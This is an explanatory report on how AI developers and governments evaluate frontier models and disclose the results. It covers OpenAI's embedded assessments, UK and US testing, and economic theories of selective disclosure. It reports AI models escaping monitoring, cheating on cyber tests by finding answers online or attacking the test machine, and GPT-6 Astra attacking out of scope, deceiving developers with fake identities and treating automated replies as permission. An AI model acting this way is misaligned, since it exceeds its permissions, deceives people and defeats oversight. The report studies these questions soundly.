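On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organizations: Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior; METR, which had already worked with OpenAI for years; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A dash in the table means that the announcements and articles discussed here don't give the term.

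| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| **Duration** | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| **Main access** | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data and records | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts | Model internals |
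| **Publication** | Two reports | — | One report, on released models only | Some findings; written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| **OpenAI's redaction rights** | Confidential information, including evidence | — | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | — |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an agreement. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received.

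Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something so serious that OpenAI never released the model, the public might not learn about it. This is a large gap because internal models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the Medicare breach.

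METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second study, on monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

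Goodfire's role is different. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as independent public reporting would be misleading.

### Apollo's rules on interviews, attestations and redactions

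*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would investigate four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can limit Apollo's work to agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It agreed not to withhold data just because the data are unfavorable. That promise will be hard to enforce, since unfavorable data can also be confidential and Apollo can't inspect the data OpenAI withholds.

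OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. Any follow-up on confidential information must go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't use Apollo to raise concerns confidentially.

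Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI confirms them in a formal attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but couldn't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true and important statement out of the report.

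OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

Apollo may already have used that right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, quoting its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single secondhand report, and OpenAI may see the matter differently. If it is accurate, the public learned about the restriction within three weeks of the announcement instead of months later in a final report. The public still wouldn't know what Apollo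 would have found without the restriction.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and many researchers told NPR the same about the program as a whole (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

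Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

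Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. They had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face report, and Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason for firing them was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Former employees may have a grievance, but they know better than most outsiders how much the agreements leave out. The firings, justified or not, could also make current employees more cautious when they speak to an evaluator.

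OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The agreements fall short of the pledge, but they are still worth having. No law forced OpenAI to sign them, and the assessors will see training records that outsiders rarely see. In the summer's monitoring study, two visiting evaluators took only three weeks to find ways for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators did not verify the fixes. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the projects a reasonable first step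 toward broader ones. OpenAI has said that the follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, will include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions, so it will be an early test of whether the projects broaden.

### What more access allows an evaluator to establish

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of background information:

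| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and answers; minimal information | Basic assurance; some vulnerabilities | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal signals; substantial information | More about what the model can do under targeted testing | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals, including the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of risk | A release decision that depends on the result |

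An evaluator at AL1 can report that a model failed a task, but one who can retrain the model can also check whether it already had the ability and the original prompts failed to bring it out.

More access also creates more risk for developers. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and limits on what each person can see.

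Under this scheme, reading a model's chain of thought still counts as the lowest level of *model* access, because the evaluator sees only text. Transluce's agreement therefore gives it fairly shallow access to the models but a lot of inside information. Of the four agreements, only Goodfire's is described mainly in terms of model internals, and it is also the one aimed most at OpenAI's own staff.

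Deeper access to a model is more valuable for some questions than others. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model's internals it could see, then looked for combinations that gave the same accuracy. If a probe with less access but more queries is equally accurate, an auditor could accept less access in exchange for more queries.

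In their first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Across 1,650 small models, more queries and larger probes mattered more than access to internals. The second task was to detect a developer that cheats by passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to internals was decisive for this task, and the layers closest to the input helped most. The third task was to use probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. For kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, more access did not always help, but larger probes did.

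The first two experiments used small artificial models, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra. Better probes might achieve more with the same resources. But the results suggest that an evaluator who can't get access to a model's internals should sometimes ask for more queries or computing power instead. They also support insisting on access to internals when the developer might be manipulating the evidence.

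Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, documents or staff, though they suggest extending their method to these. Some of the questions at OpenAI can't be answered without records. Apollo, for example, wants to know whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Even complete access to a model's internals would show only what it might do, so Apollo needs records of what it did. Apollo can't reach a general conclusion if OpenAI supplies records for only a small part of the model's internal use.

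## When governments test restricted models, do the results become public?

The UK AI Security Institute regularly publishes results on models that few people can use. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published very little about American models since June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. Both agencies get unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers.

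### What the UK institute reports

In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to Project Glasswing. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. Tech Jacks Solutions reported these figures but said it could not open the institute's page to confirm them. With only 10 attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the later one, so chance could explain some of the improvement.

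The institute gives the same tests to models from competing developers. The table shows results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, with the April result for Mythos Preview added. A dash means neither account gives a figure.

| Model | Developer | Average pass rate, expert-level tasks | 32-step attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
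| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | — |

OpenAI could not easily have made this comparison itself, because it had no obvious way to test Mythos Preview. The result also bears on Anthropic's decision to restrict that model, since GPT-5.5, which had a version for ordinary users, did about as well on these tests. GPT-5.5's default safeguards block some of this work, but the underlying skill was less rare than readers of Anthropic's launch announcement might have thought.

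The institute also explains the limits of its tests. According to a summary of its April post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the model might fail against a well-defended company.

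In July, the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer running the test. According to The Decoder, the institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributed much of the difference between models to training methods. A developer would struggle to show this using only its own models.

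### A less favorable result for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it said the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. On September 28, the institute published a test in which Astra did much worse than Sol.

The test used a simulation to measure how often models carried out unauthorized supply chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

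Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. Customers therefore shouldn't rely on clear instructions alone, or on automated replies to permission requests, to keep a model in scope.

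OpenAI and the institute could both be right. OpenAI's claim covers browsing and office work, while the institute ran a security exercise with Astra's cyber filters switched off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that even in OpenAI's own simulation of coding tasks, Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials. The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see such attacks.

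### Zero Energy and the gaps in the UK record

On December 1, the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

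Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per success for the newer model and $429 for the older one. It also lists the institute's many caveats, including that the models ran without safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the test setup. The institute also admitted that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These details let a company with a security team and a properly isolated network see why it might do better than the simulated one.

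SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and the firm's chief technology officer had praised GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's August announcement. The firm therefore isn't completely independent of OpenAI, though this doesn't cast much doubt on the results.

The institute tests models before release, but its reports can come out weeks afterward. The Astra report appeared 25 days after the launch, though Socket had already discussed the UK test in early September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the Zero Energy results, and the prime minister saw the findings before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

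The institute also doesn't publish a separate report on every model it tests. On October 12, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all the other models. As of November 25, the institute's website listed no report on Argon. The institute may still have been working on one, or it may have shared the results only with Google and the government.

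The reports it does publish contain almost no outcome data from restricted-access programs.

### The pause in US reports

The US government used to publish this kind of result. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute jointly reported on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this and adds that the center was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or explain the pause.

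In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, so it would probably publish less than the institute even without a pause.

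Some results have still come out. The UK institute's July posts include a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, so testers don't need a confidential agreement with its developer. This may explain why the assessment was published while reports on American models were withheld, which could otherwise look selective.

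In October, the company Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the center. It contains 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it and that the best were right about 67% of the time. On November 24, the center asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how to measure the help that AI gives its users. The draft may improve other people's tests, but it doesn't replace the center's missing reports on particular models.

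### Who could use GPT-5.6?

OpenAI gave a small group of partners early access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 and launched it generally on July 9.

Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the preview. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had limited the preview at the government's request and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government" (both quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Altman's reported words imply that officials could turn a customer down, while the public statement could mean that OpenAI only sent them a list.

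In its statement, OpenAI gives no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't say how many there were or whether the government rejected any. The government doesn't appear to have published its criteria or what it found when it reviewed the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks of restricted access made the release safer. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, saying it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

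The government had intervened more forcefully earlier in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times article in Russian, officials acted after finding a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models for several weeks. The threat of such restrictions may give developers good reason to go along with a review that is officially voluntary.

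### The unpublished framework

The executive order of June 2 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing advanced models. Developers could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. Under the order, this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The framework was supposed to define which models qualify for review and set rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The order classifies the tests of cyber abilities and doesn't require publication of the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

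On August 4, officials went over the framework with invited companies and told them it would stay private. Semafor reports that officials nevertheless planned a public event to promote it.

In September, more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish its AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and pro-consumer groups such as Public Citizen. They argued that the government has a basic responsibility to explain how it reviews models, and that secrecy could help the largest AI companies keep their lead.

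Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and its legal basis, and it sued that month to enforce the request. The government soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the involvement of White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and US Chief Technology Officer Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said the lawsuit would continue and that she expected an agreement soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

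As of early December, the White House had apparently still not published the framework. In October, a new presidential task force announced that developers must tell the government about security incidents involving their models, but this requirement doesn't cover what the government discloses to the public.

### Anthropic's refusal of a UK test

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first submitting it to the UK institute. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although similar US organizations did get access.

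Anthropic gave no public reason. It also gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The closest it came to an explanation was an earlier statement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The institute later published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold it.

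That suspicion became more plausible on September 25, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the White House had asked both companies to let US authorities test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American explanation: "Because they're American companies". These reports don't prove that the request applied to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also have wanted to avoid the UK institute, which had reported in August that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during its tests, but there is no direct evidence for that motive.

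The United States reversed its request in October. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that Narayan was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Under a voluntary system, a developer or its home government can keep a model out of the public record without giving a reason, and readers may not notice the gap. The public learned of this one from the Financial Times. The gap may also be hard to fill later, because a test in October would come too late for a customer who started using Mythos 5.1 in September.

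### Should government reviews stay secret?

The White House has not explained why it is keeping the framework private. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests it could reasonably argue that published criteria would show attackers what reviewers check and what they miss. Models can also learn a test that circulates too widely, which makes their scores less informative. These are good reasons to hide test questions and attack methods. But the government could publish which models qualify, who reviews them and how long a review takes, since an attacker would learn little from that.

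A US agency can publish test results while withholding dangerous details, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did in November. It reported on secret tests in which four public AI services gave information that could help with an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO withheld its prompts, its methods for bypassing safeguards and, in the detailed findings, the names of the services. The companies sent written responses, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests included too few trials to compare the services.

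Restricted models may be more dangerous than public ones, and criminals could use even a score published without details to decide which model is worth stealing. But defenders need the same information. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to revisit their risk assessments. A confidential briefing could have reached large banks and power companies, but probably not the thousands of smaller organizations that face the same attacks.

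Secrecy might also make companies more candid, since a developer may show officials an embarrassing failure if it knows they won't publish it. The UK experience is some evidence against this, because OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra even though the institute publishes unfavorable results. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI held back, or whether the institute agreed to leave anything out. The government could protect candor by keeping technical records confidential and publishing only the main conclusions.

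The main argument against the secret framework is that developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Semafor reports that companies left out of the briefings may decide not to take part because they know too little. Supporters of the framework could reply that few companies build models powerful enough to need review, and officials can brief those few directly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. But Gold writes that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out, and a developer that hasn't seen the definition of a covered model can't be sure whether its own model is covered.

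Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the government could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more influence and money. Congress could check the findings confidentially if it saw them, but in August it was still asking why the reports had stopped. In the Protect Democracy lawsuit, a court can also make the government justify what it blacks out.

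## Why do developers publish some outcomes and withhold others?

OpenAI's announcements about Trusted Access for Cyber through August 2026 give many test scores but no rejection figures. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly by looking at how companies decide what to tell investors. Their models help readers judge which omissions are suspicious.

### When silence should count as bad news

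In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm often can't benefit from hiding a bad result. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Suppose also that publishing is free, firms can stay silent but can't lie, and everyone knows that every firm has a result.

If only firms with results above 90 publish, readers will expect a firm that doesn't publish to have a result of about 45, the average of everything from 0 to 90. A firm with a result of 60 then looks better if it publishes. Once all firms above 45 publish, the expected result for the rest drops to 22.5, so a firm with a result of 30 has a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, repeats until only a firm with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Smith makes the same argument in a set of Stanford University notes,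 *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, using students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

Restricted-access programs have left too many outcomes unpublished for this argument to describe them, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. The two best-known explanations are that publishing has disadvantages for the firm and that outsiders don't know whether the firm has any data.

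#### If publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia added a cost to the argument in 1983. Call the cost c and measure it in the same points as the results. A firm at the threshold T does equally well either way. Publishing earns it T − c, and silence earns it the average result of silent firms, which is T/2:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If the cost of publishing is 10 points, firms with results below 20 stay silent, and if it is 30, those below 60 stay silent. At 50 or more, no firm publishes. Silence is weaker evidence of a bad result when the cost is high, because many silent firms have respectable results.

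Smith points out that publishing doesn't raise the audience's opinion of firms on average, because the firms that stay silent lose as much reputation as the firms that publish gain. Firms would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to publish, even when the information would benefit society.

#### If outsiders don't know whether data exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information they could release without harming the business, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

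Let p be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that a firm has data. Silent firms come in two kinds:

- Firms without data make up a share 1 − p of all firms. Outsiders expect their true results to average 50.
- Firms with data below the threshold T make up a share p × T/100. Their results average T/2.

The average outcome that outsiders expect of a silent firm is therefore:

[(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × T/100]

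A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. Writing t for T/100 and multiplying out gives:

p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution, converted back to the 100-point scale, is:

T = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

For p = 0.75, this is 100 × (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 33. Out of 100 firms, 25 have no data and average 50, and another 25 have results below 33 and average about 17. The 50 silent firms therefore average about 33, which matches the formula.

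| Probability that the firm has data | Firms with data stay silent below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 90% |

As outsiders become more certain that data exist, fewer firms can hide their results, and those that stay silent look worse. This is a main argument for registering programs in advance.

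The probability that a developer has the information differs among the five reportable kinds. It is close to 1 for admissions, refusals and suspended accounts, because the developer makes those decisions itself. Dye's model therefore does little to explain why those figures are missing. A better explanation is that publishing them would disadvantage the developer. Smith makes the same distinction for ordinary companies.

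A developer is less likely to learn how customers benefited, since they may never tell it what they fixed. Whether it learns of incidents depends on how well it monitors its models. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first breach by one of its models, so its silence in May 2026 wasn't concealment, though an outsider could not have known that at the time.

### What the models leave out

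Both models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which one player, the sender, could reveal private information to another, the receiver. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding to work.

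Readers of AI announcements seldom learn later what a missing figure was, so they get little of this feedback. A developer may therefore lose less by staying silent than either model implies.

A developer that withholds a result isn't always hiding bad news. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safest choice for a firm that doesn't know what its audience prefers. They also cite research in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from those rated lower still. A high rejection rate, for example, isn't obviously good or bad. If OpenAI announced that it rejected 60% of applicants, people worried about attackers might be reassured, but independent researchers might be angry. We therefore can't infer from OpenAI's silence that the rate is embarrassingly high or low.

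Companies also publish more bad news than the models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they reveal a problem late. A developer that has admitted some failures is more believable when it reports a success, so reputation could help explain why OpenAI published unfavorable results in the GPT-6 Astra system card and keeps a page of its own incidents.

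### What developers gain and lose by publishing

The table applies seven incentives to the five kinds of information. Direct evidence of developers' motives is scarce, so the last column shows what supports each row.

| Incentive | Favors publishing | Favors withholding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity, sales and stock offerings | Good evaluation results; benefits | Misuse and incidents; error rates | Evidence from leaderboards; inference for the rest |
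| Trade secrets | Scores without methods | Details of evaluations and use | An analyst's account of AI companies |
| Partners' confidentiality | Combined totals for use and benefits | Each partner's benefits and incidents | Inference from gaps in partner data |
| Legal liability | Incidents that outsiders will probably discover | Misuse, incidents and error rates that only the developer can see | Economic theory; inference for AI |
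| Danger of publishing attack details | Benefits, once flaws have fixes | Evaluation methods; how safeguards and vetting fail | Developers' stated policies |
| Being the only firm to admit failures | Incidents, once rivals have published theirs | Misuse and incidents; error rates | Inference from dates |
| Regulators' goodwill | Evaluation results; incidents under control | Incidents that officials want kept quiet | Inference; the evidence is mixed |

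A large count of repaired flaws brings news coverage, as Anthropic's totals for Project Glasswing did, and may attract customers, while a count of suspended accounts offers no such reward. Judging by what investors generally want, a stock offering should strengthen this bias toward favorable results, because a company about to sell shares wants to show growth rather than risks. The effect has a limit, since investors may sue a company that left out a serious problem.

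Competition also affects which good news a developer releases. Smith notes that firms tend to reveal good news that discourages rivals and withhold good news that would encourage them. A record score on an attack benchmark may discourage a competitor, while a breakdown of what security teams use the model for would show that competitor which products to build. This could be one reason developers publish so many scores and so little about use, though no developer has given this explanation.

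Protecting trade secrets is a motive that is easier to document. Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* covers a January 2025 study by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates for AI regulation. The study compared the documentation of seven models from five developers on 21 measures and found that it tended to get worse as companies released updates more gradually. The study's author, David Robusto, said that secrecy gives a company "a large competitive advantage" because rivals can use any detail it releases. He also said that documentation takes a lot of time and companies struggle to keep up with their own releases. Some gaps may therefore come from a shortage of staff rather than a decision to hide anything.

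Developers' concern about revealing secrets to rivals better explains why they withhold methods than why they withhold totals. A rival could learn something from a description of how OpenAI trained its cyber model, but not much from the number of accounts OpenAI suspended last quarter. The same concern dominated the companies' negotiations with outside evaluators.

Partners have their own information to protect. A bank that found 400 serious flaws in its software may not want its customers to know, even if it fixed all of them. Fewer than half of the partners in Anthropic's survey disclosed how many issues they had patched. The others may have been embarrassed or bound by contracts, or they may have kept poor records. Partners' reluctance to disclose flaws should also reduce reports of incidents on their systems.

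Legal liability can encourage developers to disclose an incident or to withhold it. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the pros and cons of disclosing even when the law requires it, because they might not get caught. A developer reasoning this way would report an incident quickly if the victim is likely to notice it, and would be tempted to keep quiet if the only evidence is in its own logs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged losses of control shows that incidents can end up in court, but not that fear of lawsuits delayed any particular disclosure.

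OpenAI and Anthropic both say they withhold information about unfixed flaws because publishing attack details is dangerous, so this explanation requires less inference. The same danger applies to some error rates. If a developer disclosed which identity check fails most often, impostors would know which one to target.

The first developer to admit failures risks having readers mistake its careful monitoring for a more dangerous model. The risk falls once others have published. Anthropic disclosed its breaches soon after OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic began looking for the breaches only after that statement, so it may not have known about them earlier.

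Regulators' goodwill is the hardest incentive to assess. A developer that publishes its tests and reports incidents promptly can show officials that it doesn't need stricter rules. But officials sometimes prefer that developers not publish. After the Medicare breach, an Australian official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A developer can also earn goodwill by reporting privately to a government, in which case the public learns nothing. No public evidence shows how often developers withhold information to please officials.

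### What happened on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that AI developers report selectively comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a leaderboard for public models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent, so two models can be compared even if they have never been paired.

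In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing privately, they collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models. Developers could test several variants, see the scores and publish only one.

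The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't name the company with 27 variants, but adds that the company then made a single model public, which ranked second.

#### How much a developer can gain

Every score includes some luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. If a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes the highest score, it is partly publishing the luckiest one. In symbols, the expected maximum of several scores is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

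E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[scoreₖ]

The size of the gain is disputed. In their summary, Singh and colleagues say that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but their main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since more variants should increase the gain. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* attributes the 100 points to controlled experiments, but the figure comes from the simulation.

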